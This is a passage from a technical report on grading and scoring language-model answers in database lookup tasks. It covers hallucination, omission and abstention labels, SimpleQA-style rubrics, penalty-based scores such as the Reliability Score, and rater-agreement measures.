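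A model might also replace a value because it conflicts with what the model learned in training. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) tested for this by having nine models turn short lists of facts into sentences. Some facts were true, some were invented, and some were false because the researchers had swapped in other names or dates. This is a writing task rather than lookup, but it tests whether models pass on values that they have reason to doubt.

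Faithfulness to the supplied facts, scored from 1 to 5, was only 0.049 points lower for false facts than for true ones. This difference may not be real, because the main model grader gave higher scores than human raters did when the facts were true. The difference was 0.177 points with a grader that agreed less well with humans.

An average drop of only 0.049 could still include serious errors, such as one output in about 80 falling from 5 to 1. Kochelka and colleagues found clear cases. Llama 4 Scout, for example, was given 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain but wrote 1620, the true year. Disbelief therefore seems to be a rare cause of error, but it is worth suspecting when an answer contradicts the supplied data and is true in the real world. Telling models to treat the supplied facts as authoritative didn't reduce the drop.

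### Finding the cause of a particular error

The most useful experiment is to give the model the correct record and ask again. But a model's answers vary between attempts, and Yang and colleagues found that simply regenerating a response often removes a referencing error. If an evaluator supplies the correct record and gets the right answer on a single rerun, the improvement may be luck.

1. Save the query, the records it returned and the exact text that reached the model, including any point where the software cut it short.
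2. Check whether that text contained the correct value, along with its column name and any linked record needed to interpret it.
3. Rerun the original question several times without changing anything.
4. Rerun it the same number of times with only the correct record supplied.

| Correct value in the original text? | Unchanged reruns | Reruns with the correct record | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
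| No | Wrong | Right | The query, a missed link or a shortened table |
| Yes | Wrong | Right | Confusion with other rows or columns |
| Yes | Mostly right | Right | An occasional slip |
| Yes or no | Wrong | Wrong | The question's wording, the model's memory, or a faulty record or reference answer |

Several reruns means more than two or three, because a mistake that occurs on 30% of attempts has about a 17% chance of not appearing even in five.

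The evaluator's next test depends on the result. If the model confuses rows or columns, the evaluator can reorder the table or put the column name beside every value. If the error remains when the model has the correct record, the evaluator can change the value in that record to test whether the model is answering from memory. If the supplied date changes from 2013 to 1975 and the model still answers 1620, it is not using the record. In the famotidine example, the evaluator would supply the prescription alone, then with the linked medicine entry. If only the second version produced the right count, the missing link caused the error.

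When no record matches a question, a wrong answer needs a different test, because there is no correct record to supply. A correct "not recorded" is also worth testing, since the model would give the same reply if it searched in the wrong place. The evaluator can add an invented record to a copy of the database, where a real one would be, and ask again. If the model still reports that nothing matches, its earlier answer was right only by chance.

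## How does a grader label a mixed or unclear answer?

A single reply can contain more than one type of error. Suppose someone asks a model for the licence holder, approval date and storage limit of Calvorin 20 mg, and it replies "Hale & Orme, 14 March 2016". The licence holder is right, the date belongs to the 10 mg strength, and the storage limit is missing. The effect on the results depends on two choices the evaluator makes before grading.

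One choice is the unit to grade, which can be the whole answer, each requested field, or each claim in the reply. The other is whether a unit can have more than one label. The table shows the rates this reply would produce. The first row assumes that a hallucination takes priority over an omission.

| Unit graded | Labels per unit | Correct | Hallucination | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | One | 0% | 100% | 0% |
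| Whole answer | Several | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Requested field | One | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Claim in the reply | One | 50% | 50% | Not measured |

Grading by claim can't detect the omission, because a missing storage limit is not a claim. With this method, padding also lowers the hallucination rate. If the model had added that Calvorin is a medicine and that it comes in a 20 mg strength, the rate would have fallen from 50% to 25% with the date still wrong. Grading by field would miss a false side effect if the model had added one, because no requested field covers side effects. The safest approach is to grade every requested field and list any extra claims separately.

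Whether a grader scores each field or the whole answer can also change which model looks better. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions that ask for three fields. One gets a single field wrong in each of 30 answers, and the other gets all three fields wrong in each of 10 answers. Both have 30 wrong fields out of 300, or 10%, but the first has 30 faulty answers and the second has 10. If a pharmacy prints all three fields on one label, the first model produces three times as many faulty labels. If staff check and correct each value separately, the two models create the same amount of work. An evaluator who grades each field can calculate the whole-answer figures later, but can't work out the field figures from whole-answer grades.

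### One label or several

An evaluator who wants one label per answer needs graders to ask questions in a fixed order, so that two graders who see the same faults choose the same label.

1. Is there a scorable answer? If not, the label is processing failure.
2. Does the answer assert anything that the records do not support? If so, the label is hallucination.
3. Is anything requested missing? If so, the label is omission, or abstention if the model supplies none of the information and says that it doesn't know or won't answer.
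4. If the answer passes all three checks, it is correct.

A hedged wrong value, such as "I think it was 14 March 2016", needs its own label between steps 2 and 3. Otherwise it would pass step 2 and count as an omission at step 3, even though it gives a wrong date.

This procedure can undercount omissions because the grader stops at the first fault, so an answer with a hallucination never reaches step 3. In the invented comparison of two models at 80% accuracy, Model A had 28 hallucinations and 8 omissions, while Model B had 8 hallucinations and 20 omissions. If 12 of Model A's 28 hallucinated answers also lacked a requested field, Model A left something out of 20 answers, the same number as Model B's recorded omissions.

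Single labels can also make an improvement look like a trade-off. If a developer removes the false claims from those 12 answers but doesn't fill the gaps, Model A's omission count rises from 8 to 20, although the model leaves out no more than before. Checking for omissions first would instead leave the hallucinations in mixed answers uncounted.

Allowing several labels per answer avoids this. Model A would have 28 answers with a hallucination and 20 with an omission, including 12 with both. The labels would add up to more than the 200 answers, so the evaluator should also report how many answers had at least one fault, which is still 40.

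In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) examined why models that know individual facts, mostly the dates of historical events, fail to combine them. They gave each of 251 failures one of six labels, including confused order or time boundaries (88 cases), format or scoring problems (70), and losing track of an intermediate fact (25). A model that loses track of a date could easily get the order wrong as well, but these counts don't show how often both happened.

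### SimpleQA's three grades

Many current grading rules come from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short recall questions that OpenAI released in 2024. Its creators, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, have a model grader compare each reply with a reference answer and give the whole reply one of three grades:

- *Correct*: the reply contains the full reference answer and doesn't contradict it.
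- *Incorrect*: the reply contradicts the reference answer in any way, even with a hedge.
- *Not attempted*: the reply doesn't give the full reference answer, but doesn't contradict it either.

One question asks which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and the correct answer is Wout Weghorst. A reply that names Weghorst but adds that Virgil van Dijk may also have scored counts as incorrect, even if the model sounds unsure. The total of incorrect answers therefore includes hedged errors, which are not hallucinations as defined here.

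"Not attempted" also does not mean the same as abstention. When the question asks for the names of Barack Obama's children, "Malia" is incorrect, but a reply that names Malia and admits to being unsure about the other child is not attempted. The first grade is hard to reconcile with the definitions, since "Malia" alone contradicts nothing. It makes sense only if giving one name implies that there are no others. On that reading, an omission is incorrect unless the reply admits it, in which case the grade is "not attempted".

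The label for a numeric answer can also depend on whether the model hedges. If the reference answer is 120,000, "100k" is graded incorrect but "around 100k" is graded not attempted, because Wei and colleagues consider the second too vague to contradict the reference answer. This is generous, since by the same logic a model could avoid an incorrect grade for a wrong approval year by putting "around" in front of it.

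The scheme has no grade for processing failures. An empty reply neither gives nor contradicts the reference answer, so it is graded "not attempted". Two later grading prompts state this explicitly. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) groups empty replies with abstentions under "not attempted", and counts even a random guess as an attempt. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) also treats an empty response as not attempted. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) assigns "not attempted" whenever the grader itself fails to return a grade, which makes a fault in the evaluator's software look like caution by the model. It would be better to grade the reply again and report any replies that still have no grade.

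### How later rules move the borders

To find unclear cases, Haas and colleagues, who revised SimpleQA, ran the original grader ten times on each reply and read the replies whose grades varied most. Common problems included correct answers with extra information, approximate numbers, soft refusals and claims that the information doesn't exist. In response, they told the grader to judge only the part of the reply that answers the question. They also changed the grade for a list of guesses, such as "either Malia and Sasha, or Malia and Jackie, or Joey and Malia", from incorrect to not attempted, because the model never commits to one answer.

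Ko, Chae and colleagues (2025), in *KoSimpleQA*, a set of 938 questions about Korean culture, started from that revised prompt and narrowed "not attempted". They had found that the grader used it for three kinds of reply that they consider incorrect:

- **Invented excuses.** Asked who was the first non-Italian to receive the International Puccini Award, a model said that it was difficult to name the person because there were no clear records. The answer is the soprano Sumi Jo.
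- **Irrelevant answers.** Asked for a painter's courtesy name, a model named the wrong painter and gave no courtesy name.
- **Gibberish.** Asked which piece the pianist Seong-jin Cho had won a competition with, a model produced broken text in a mixture of languages.

With the new prompt, the grader's agreement with human experts on whether one model's replies were incorrect or not attempted rose from 75% to 98%. Part of that gain may be because the experts and the grader were now applying the same definition.

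The change makes sense for invented excuses, since "there are no clear records" is an untrue claim, like a false "not recorded". Calling gibberish incorrect is less helpful in a lookup test, because it groups broken output with misread tables, and the two need different fixes.

The new prompt also has a rule that conflicts with its examples. The added rule labels a reply incorrect if the model expresses uncertainty but still speculates or gives a partial explanation. But the prompt keeps the earlier examples that label a list of guesses "not attempted", as well as a reply that names only Malia and admits not knowing the rest. Graders could reasonably follow either the rule or the examples.

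Yu and colleagues don't use a middle grade. Their annotators decide only whether the final answer matches the reference. Incomplete answers, replies with no extractable answer, and abstentions on real-world facts within the model's training period all count as incorrect. This is harsh as a general rule, but their main measure includes only questions whose component facts the model has already answered correctly one by one. It is reasonable there because a model that declines to combine those facts has failed the task.

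Some of their rules would not suit a register. They accept a year that is off by one, to allow for differences between calendars, but an approval year that is off by one is wrong. One of their examples also shows that a correct answer can be labelled wrong when the reference answer gives only one of several possibilities. The question, as printed, asks what happened after Sputnik 1 but before the moon landing. A model answered with Yuri Gagarin's flight, and the reference answer was the Cuban Missile Crisis. Gagarin flew in 1961, between the two events, yet the example appears as a failure in which the model lost an intermediate fact. A lookup test would have the same problem if the question was "Name one Nordvik Labs medicine" and the grader accepted only Ostrevane.

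*Cortex* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to make models retain information after it leaves their prompt, also uses three grades. Its grader marks an answer "incorrect" if it is wrong, incomplete or contradictory, or if it adds a false claim, and "not attempted" if it is too vague to make a factual claim. This matches Yu and colleagues' rule for partial answers but not for vague ones.

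Another option is to add a grade such as "partially correct", which Jackson and colleagues use for an answer that is accurate but has the wrong level of detail. For a fuel whose heating value is 24.8, "25" is partially correct. But if the answer is software version 1.5.0, "1.5" is incorrect, because identifiers must match exactly. Treating the two differently would be useful for a register with both measurements and licence numbers. The partial grade is harder to apply to measurements, since under their prompt "100.2 million" is correct for 100 million but "28.1 million" is only partially correct for 28 million.

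Small differences in a rubric's wording can change the grade an answer receives. *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (2025) lists missing information under both "incorrect" and "not attempted". To be graded "not attempted", a reply must meet four conditions at once, including admitting inability and asking for clarification. Under a literal reading, a plain "I don't know" would count as incorrect because it doesn't ask for clarification. The researchers probably didn't intend this.

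### Five borderline answers

The replies below are all about Calvorin 20 mg. The grades come from applying each published rule as written, so a model grader might decide differently.

| Question | Reply | Ordered procedure | Wei and colleagues | Ko and colleagues | Yu and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues (*Cortex*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval date? | "The register gives no approval date." | Hallucination | Unclear | Unclear | Incorrect | Incorrect |
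| Storage limit? | "Below 25 °F." | Hallucination | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Approval date? | "2 June 2019, and Nordvik Labs holds the licence." | Hallucination | Correct | Correct | Correct | Incorrect |
| Approval date? | "Fairly recently." | Omission | Not attempted | Incorrect | Incorrect | Not attempted |
| Approval date and storage limit? | "2 June 2019. I'm not sure about the storage limit." | Omission | Not attempted | Unclear | Incorrect | Incorrect |

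Four of the five replies are incorrect under both the rules of Yu and colleagues and the *Cortex* rules, but only one is clearly incorrect under the original SimpleQA rules.

A false "not recorded" is the most troublesome answer to label with a grading prompt written for recall tests. Wei and colleagues mark "Barack Obama does not have any children" incorrect, but that is a claim about Obama, not about what a source contains. Haas and colleagues label a reply that "the provided text" has no information on the subject as not attempted, and Ko and colleagues keep that example alongside their rule against invented reasons. The example does little harm in a recall test, where there is no text. In a lookup test, it would group a false statement about the register with an honest "I don't know". It could also deny a model credit for correctly reporting that Pelmadine has no recorded storage limit.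 The prompt should state that "not recorded" is an answer, which is correct if it matches the reference and wrong if it doesn't.

A reply with the wrong unit is incorrect under all the rules. The number is right, but 25 °F is about −4 °C, so anyone who followed the reply would freeze the tablets. A program that extracts only the number would miss the error. Wei and colleagues allow a reply to leave out a unit that the question specifies, but not to give a different one. A bare "25" would therefore be correct if the question asked for degrees Celsius.

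The false licence holder passes under three of the rules because it doesn't contradict the reference answer, which is only a date. The *Cortex* rule is stricter because it forbids added false claims, but a model grader that sees only the question, the reference answer and the reply can't check who holds the licence for an invented medicine. The grader needs the full record as well to apply that rule.

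"Fairly recently" is too vague to check. "Some time after 2015" would be harder to grade, because it is true but doesn't answer the question. Under the *Cortex* rules, a grader could mark it incorrect because it is incomplete, or not attempted because it is vague. The ordered procedure gives the same result for both replies, since neither contains the requested date.

When the last reply is graded as a whole, none of the five labels shows that it gave the right date and acknowledged the gap. Grading by field would record one correct value and one abstention.

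## How should the outcomes be turned into a score?

Once each reply has a label, the evaluator has to decide how many points each label is worth. Accuracy, the simplest score, gives one point for a correct answer and none for anything else, so an invented approval date scores the same as "I don't know".

### Why accuracy rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that if abstentions and wrong answers both score zero, abstaining is never a model's best choice, however unsure it is. The paper compares this to an exam with no penalty for mistakes, where a student who wants the highest mark should guess rather than leave a blank, because a guess might earn a point. Developers use test scores to choose training data and methods, so tests that reward guessing help to produce models that guess. The proof doesn't measure how far real training pushes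 models towards guessing.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as either right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, grades conversations on a ten-point scale, but under its instructions "I don't know" could score lower than a reply with factual errors.

A model with access to records still has an incentive to guess when its search doesn't settle the question. Suppose a user asks for the approval date of Calvorin without giving the strength. A model that picks one of the two rows has about an even chance of matching the reference answer, while a model that asks which strength the user means scores zero.

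### What a wrong answer should cost

The usual remedy is to take points off for wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −L. If the model's chance of being right is q, its expected score for answering is q − (1 − q)L, which is above zero only when q is greater than L/(1 + L).

Kalai and colleagues start from the other end. They choose a confidence threshold t and set the cost of a wrong answer at t/(1 − t). Answering then pays when:

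- q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) > 0
- q(1 − t) > (1 − q)t
- q > t

| Cost of a wrong answer | Answering pays when the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 (accuracy) | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 10 | 90.9% |

The 2025 paper gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but its formula gives 3. A later version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), uses 3.

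That version also describes an equivalent scale on which a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns t and a wrong answer earns 0. The incentives are the same because the two scales differ only by an added constant and a scale factor. However, at a 90% threshold, a lead of 0.10 on the penalty scale becomes 0.01 on the abstention-reward scale. Readers need to know which scale a study used to judge whether a difference is large.

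An experiment in the 2026 paper shows that the penalty for a wrong answer can determine whether an improvement raises the score. Four models answered the SimpleQA questions. The researchers then added a simple check in which the model answered twice, judged whether its answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. The table gives average points per question.

| Model | Accuracy, without check | Accuracy, with check | Penalty of 1, without check | Penalty of 1, with check |
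|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The check removed some correct answers along with the wrong ones. For all four models, a developer who scored by accuracy would therefore reject it, while one who subtracted a point for each wrong answer would adopt it.

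### F1, the net score and the hallucination rate

Evaluators of recall tests use several scores that combine correct answers, incorrect answers and abstentions. In the formulas below, c, i and p are the numbers of correct, incorrect and partially correct answers, a is the number of abstentions, and N is the total number of questions.

Wei and colleagues proposed an F1 score for SimpleQA. It has the same form as the F1 used for lists, but it combines the share of all questions that the model got right, c/N, with the share of attempted questions that it got right, c/(c + i). The result simplifies to:

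F1 = 2c / (N + c + i)

This score discourages some guesses, but not many. Suppose a model attempts one more question instead of abstaining, with a chance q of being right. The top of the fraction grows by 2q on average and the bottom grows by 1. The expected F1 is higher than before when:

- 2(c + q) / (N + c + i + 1) > 2c / (N + c + i)
- q > c / (N + c + i)

The right-hand side is half of the current F1. A model with an F1 of 0.90 gains from any guess that is more than 45% likely to be right, and a model with an F1 of 0.20 gains from any guess that is more than 10% likely to be right. The weaker a model is, the more F1 encourages it to guess, even though the score is meant to discourage hallucination.

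The *net score* is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It corresponds to a penalty of 1, so answering pays above a 50% chance of being right, whatever the model's current score. Meta's CRAG benchmark used a similar scale in 2024, with 1 for a perfect answer, 0.5 for an acceptable one, 0 for a missing one and −1 for an incorrect one. Jackson and colleagues use the same idea, without the half point, in their Omniscience Index:

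Omniscience Index = 100(c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Partially correct answers neither earn nor lose points, but they count in the total. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) renamed the index "Net Score" and removed questions that had become too easy. A model's score could therefore fall between the two versions without the model getting worse.

A model can get a net score of zero by answering every question and getting half of them wrong, or by never answering. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this problem. A model that always abstained would have ranked fourth among the 36 models they tested. Even the most cautious real model attempted 42% of the questions, but the example shows why a net score should be reported with the number of attempts.

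Jackson and colleagues also report a hallucination rate:

Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The denominator contains only the questions that the model did not get fully right. The rate therefore measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one, not how often a user receives a wrong answer. The two can point in opposite directions, as with these invented models:

| | Model C | Model D |
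|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80 | 40 |
| Wrong | 15 | 30 |
| Abstained | 5 | 30 |
| Wrong answers as a share of all 100 questions | 15% | 30% |
| Wrong answers as a share of attempted questions | 16% | 43% |
| Hallucination rate | 75% (15 of 20) | 50% (30 of 60) |

Model C gives half as many wrong answers as Model D but has the higher hallucination rate. If Model C learned the answer to one of the five questions it abstained on, its rate would rise to 79% (15 of 19), even though it would give one more correct answer and no more wrong ones. The rate is useful for studying how a model behaves when it doesn't know an answer, but it is a poor way to choose a model for a pharmacy, where the number of wrong answers that reach the staff is what matters.

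The table gives these scores for two real models on SimpleQA, using results from the 2026 paper. The last three rows are calculated from the paper's percentages. SimpleQA has no grade for partially correct answers, so p is zero.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (accuracy) | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| Not attempted | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| F1 | 23.4% | 20.9% |
| Net score | −4.8 | −56.2 |
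| Hallucination rate | 24.8% | 96.7% |

o4-mini has the higher accuracy, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini is slightly ahead on F1 and far ahead on the other two scores. When both models were told never to abstain, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy in the original test therefore came from abstaining more often, not from having less knowledge.

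### Databases with questions that have no answer

All these scores assume that every question has an answer. When a question can't be answered from the records, declining is correct, not neutral. The *Reliability Score*, which the TrustSQL benchmark introduced in 2024, gives credit for declining such questions. Later that year, it became the official measure of a competition to build systems that turn hospital staff's questions into database queries. The competition's rules set the main penalty at 10 (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2024, *Overview of the EHRSQL 2024 Shared Task on Reliable Text-to-SQL Modeling*).

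| Can the database answer the question? | System's response | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Runs a query that returns the right result | 1 |
| Yes | Declines | 0 |
| Yes | Runs a query that returns a wrong result | −10 |
| No | Declines | 1 |
| No | Gives a query anyway | −10 |

The final score is the average number of points per question, written as a percentage, so it can range from −1,000% to 100%. The test had 1,167 questions, of which 233 were unanswerable. A system that declined every question would score 20%.

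Declining has an expected score slightly above zero when a system can't tell whether a question is answerable. If the chance that it is unanswerable is e, answering has the higher expected score only when q exceeds (L + e)/(1 + L), where L is the penalty for a wrong answer and q is the chance that the question has an answer and the system gets it right. With a penalty of 10 and a 5% chance that the question is unanswerable, the threshold rises from 90.9% to 91.4%.

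The organisers also calculated scores with no penalty and with a penalty equal to the number of questions. The gaps between these scores show how many wrong responses each team gave, and the table includes this number for five of the eight teams.

| Team | Wrong responses | Penalty 0 | Penalty 10 | Penalty 1,167 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LG AI Research & KAIST | 8 | 88.2 | 81.3 | −711.8 |
| KU-DMIS | 15 | 72.1 | 59.2 | −1,427.9 |
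| AIRI NLP | 29 | 68.9 | 44.0 | −2,831.1 |
| Saama Technologies | 20 | 53.2 | 36.1 | −1,946.8 |
| Project PRIMUS | 849 | 14.1 | −713.4 | about −84,900 |
| Declining every question | 0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

The penalty determines which system is best and whether any system is worth using. AIRI NLP beat Saama Technologies at a penalty of 10, but it gave nine more wrong responses, so Saama scores higher once the penalty passes about 20. At the highest penalty, even the winning team, with eight mistakes, scores far below a system that never answers.

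The five cases don't match the error categories used for the medicines register. A query that returns eight of nine medicines gives a wrong result and loses 10 points, the same as one that returns a date for the wrong patient. The score for a false "not recorded" depends on how the system produced it. If the system declines a question that the database can answer, it scores 0. If it runs a bad query that finds nothing, it loses 10 points, although the user may read much the same message in both cases. An evaluator who cares about omissions should count them before calculating the score, because nobody can recover the count from the score.

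*M3*, a system that lets researchers question a hospital database in plain English, shows how much unanswerable questions can matter. Al Attrach, Moreira and colleagues (2025), in *M3*, drew 100 answerable and 100 unanswerable questions from the competition's test set. With the open model gpt-oss-20B, the system answered 93 of the answerable questions correctly but declined only 69 of the unanswerable ones. The researchers classified the other 31 outcomes as follows:

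- 15 replies drew on general knowledge, such as the side effects of a drug, instead of saying that the database could not answer.
- 12 replies ran a real query but misdescribed the result. Asked for invoice numbers, for example, the model returned event numbers and labelled them as invoice numbers.
- Four were requests for clarification or misreadings of the question.

Al Attrach and colleagues don't report a Reliability Score, but one can be estimated from their counts. If all 31 count as errors and the two samples are weighted to match the competition's mix of questions, the score is about 88% with no penalty (80% × 0.93 + 20% × 0.69) and about −30% at a penalty of 10. Although the system gets 93% of answerable questions right, its score at a penalty of 10 is well below the 20% it would get by declining every question.

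A high penalty also magnifies faults in the test. One question that Al Attrach and colleagues gave two models was how many days had passed since a patient's last stay in the discharge lounge. The reference query counted from the patient's arrival there, while both models counted from the departure. Either reading is defensible, but with a penalty of 10, the choice between them changes a system's total by 11 points. The researchers blamed ambiguous wording for the errors on five of the ten questions that at least one model missed.

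*Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (Song, Ward and colleagues, 2026) used the Reliability Score to decide when a system should withhold an answer. The agents were models that answered questions about intensive care records by writing queries step by step and inspecting the results. A separate program read each agent's queries, error messages and results, estimated the chance that its answer was correct, and withheld the answer if the estimate fell below the threshold for the chosen penalty. The table gives points per question for GPT-4o.

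| | Penalty 1 | Penalty 4 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 0.08 | −1.08 | −3.02 |
| GPT-4o with the monitoring program | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Declining every question | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

At a penalty of 1, the program cut the share of questions answered from 84% to 55% and raised the accuracy of those answers from 54% to 69%. At a penalty of 9, its estimate exceeded 90% on only three of 2,101 questions, and the score rose from −3.02 to 0.03 because the program withheld almost every answer. GPT-4o is also an old model, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems. They are not directly comparable with the competition's scores either, because only 3% of these questions were unanswerable.

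### Scoring Models A and B

The two invented models from the start of this report each answered 160 of 200 register questions correctly. Model A had 28 hallucinations, 8 omissions and 4 processing failures, and Model B had 8, 20 and 12. The scores below give one point for each correct answer and zero for each processing failure.

| Cost of a hallucination | Cost of an omission | Model A | Model B |
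|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| 1 | 0 | 66 | 76 |
| 10 | 0 | −60 | 40 |
| 1 | 5 | 46 | 26 |

For example, Model A's net score is 100 × (160 − 28)/200, or 66. The score in the last row also subtracts 40 points for Model A's 8 omissions and 100 for Model B's 20, before dividing by 200. Model B leads by 100 points in one row and trails by 20 in another, although the replies are the same in every row.

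Which row is right depends on what happens after someone reads the reply. Suppose a pharmacy uses the register to print storage labels, and each correct answer saves three minutes. A later check catches half of the wrong limits, which waste 10 minutes each. The other half lead staff to relabel stock and waste 50 minutes each. A wrong limit therefore wastes 30 minutes on average, ten times what a correct answer saves. A missing limit adds no time, because the label won't print and someone looks the limit up as before. The third row uses these weights, so the pharmacy should choose Model B.

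Now suppose a safety officer needs a list of every medicine made at a factory with a contamination problem. A false entry leads to an unnecessary phone call, but an omitted medicine stays on sale. If the officer judges an omission to be five times as harmful as a false entry, the fourth row applies and Model A is better.

Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, but consider this impractical because harm varies with the question, the application and the users. They are right about a public leaderboard that serves everyone, but rough weights are often enough for someone choosing a model for one job. If h is the harm from a hallucination and m the harm from an omission, Model A's failures do 28h + 8m of harm and Model B's do 8h + 20m. Model A is better only if 20h is less than 12m, which means that an omission must be more than 1.67 times as harmful as a hallucination.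 The pharmacy needs to know only whether that is true, not whether the right penalty is 8 or 12.

Clinical evidence can help to decide which side a use falls on. In the consultation notes that Asgari and colleagues studied, a hallucination was about 2.6 times as likely as an omission to be serious. That would favour Model B if only serious errors mattered and all of them mattered equally, but a hospital would need its own figures for record lookup.

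Processing failures need a weight too. A weight of zero is reasonable if the user sees an error message and tries again. If a missing reply does as much harm as an omission, Model B's 12 failures get the same weight as omissions, and Model A is then the better choice whenever an omission does more harm than a hallucination.

### Do models follow a stated scoring rule?

A penalty for wrong answers can change how models rank without changing how they behave. Kalai and colleagues want it to change both, so they propose stating the rule in the prompt. The prompt would include the penalty for a mistake and an instruction to answer only if more than, say, 75% confident. They argue that this is fairer, as it is for students, and that a single model could then do best at every threshold by adjusting how often it answers.

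The four models in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the consistency check, so each would have scored higher by never answering.

Smaller open models hardly respond to the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on short recall questions. With a stated threshold of 75%, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", the figure rose to 91%. A model that followed the rule would abstain at least as often when the threshold rose from 50% to 90%, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with the added line and by 5.5 points without it.

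The line raised abstention from 4% to 54% even when the prompt contained no scoring rule. So a rise in abstention after an evaluator states a penalty is not evidence that the model understood the penalty. Two tests with the same penalty but different reply instructions can also give very different scores.

One explanation is that the models don't know how likely they are to be right. Moon tested this by showing them one of their own answers, stating the probability that it was correct, and asking whether to give it or abstain. The models averaged 0.037 on a measure where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold. Some models seemed to rely partly on their own view of the answer instead of the stated probability, so the test doesn't fully separate poor self-knowledge from failure to apply the rule.

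Training has had mixed results. Moon trained one of the models, OLMo 3, to answer or abstain according to thresholds of 50% and 90%. It answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at an easier threshold of 30%, which it had not seen in training. At a 75% threshold it answered 1% of questions, but more than 90% when Moon added the instruction "Keep your reply to a few words". A version trained on four thresholds behaved more consistently, but at 75% it still did no better than always abstaining.

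*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared training a model to abstain with leaving it unchanged and training a separate selector to decide which answers to release. The tests used Qwen3-14B at thresholds of 65% and 85%. None of the four variants of reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to the points it earns, was consistently better than the others. The selector did better than a filter based on the original model's own confidence. On TriviaQA, a set of recall questions, the selector released answers to 30.9% of questions, compared with 20.2% for the filter, and 14.5% of its released answers were wrong, compared with 23.0%.

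The selector did not transfer well to a different set of questions, NQ-Open. It still beat the filter there but scored below constant abstention. Moon found a similar weakness in a threshold applied outside the model. The threshold worked at 50% when Moon had adjusted the confidence estimates on the same kind of questions, but estimates adjusted on TriviaQA led to too many wrong answers on questions about less popular subjects.

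Processing failures are also scored differently in the two approaches that Terven and colleagues compare. An empty or cut-off reply from a model trained to abstain counts as a wrong answer and loses points, whereas the selector and the filter reject such a reply, which scores zero. This difference can't explain the selector's lead over the filter, since both have the same advantage, but it complicates any comparison between the selector and the trained models.

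Both studies test recall, where a model has little evidence beyond its own confidence. A system that looks up records has more, such as whether a query failed or returned no rows, and the program that Song and colleagues built uses this evidence. For a register, it therefore makes more sense to apply the threshold in separate software than to state it in the prompt, because the model may not comply. The software's confidence estimates would still need checking against graded answers from the same register, and rechecking whenever the records or the questions change.

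## How far do human raters agree on the labels?

The scores for Models A and B don't account for possible disagreement over the labels. A second rater might have counted 5 or 11 hallucinations for Model B instead of 8. Evaluators check for this by having two people label the same answers independently and measuring how often they agree. When errors are rare, the usual measures can suggest very different levels of agreement for the same labels.

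### Percentage agreement, kappa and AC1

Suppose two raters read 200 answers and flag the ones that contain a hallucination. *Percentage agreement* is the share of answers on which they made the same decision:

Percentage agreement = (answers both flag + answers neither flags) / all answers

Two people who flagged answers at random would still agree on many of them. *Cohen's kappa* allows for this by measuring how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the raters achieved:

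Kappa = (A − E) / (1 − E)

Here A is the percentage agreement, written as a fraction, and E is the agreement expected by chance. If one rater flags a share p of the answers and the other a share q, then:

E = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree, 0 when they agree no more often than chance would predict, and negative when they agree less often than that. *Gwet's AC1* has the same formula but estimates chance differently. If m is the average of p and q, then:

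E = 2m(1 − m)

When nearly every answer gets the same label, the two estimates diverge, with kappa's E close to 1 and AC1's close to 0. The table compares two invented sets of 200 answers, with six disputed in each.

| | Hallucinations rare | Hallucinations common |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters flag | 1 | 97 |
| Only rater 1 flags | 3 | 3 |
| Only rater 2 flags | 3 | 3 |
| Neither flags | 193 | 97 |
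| Percentage agreement | 97% | 97% |
| Kappa | 0.23 | 0.94 |
| AC1 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Agreement on flagged answers | 25% | 97% |
| Agreement on unflagged answers | 98% | 97% |

In the first column, each rater flags four answers, or 2%. The calculations are:

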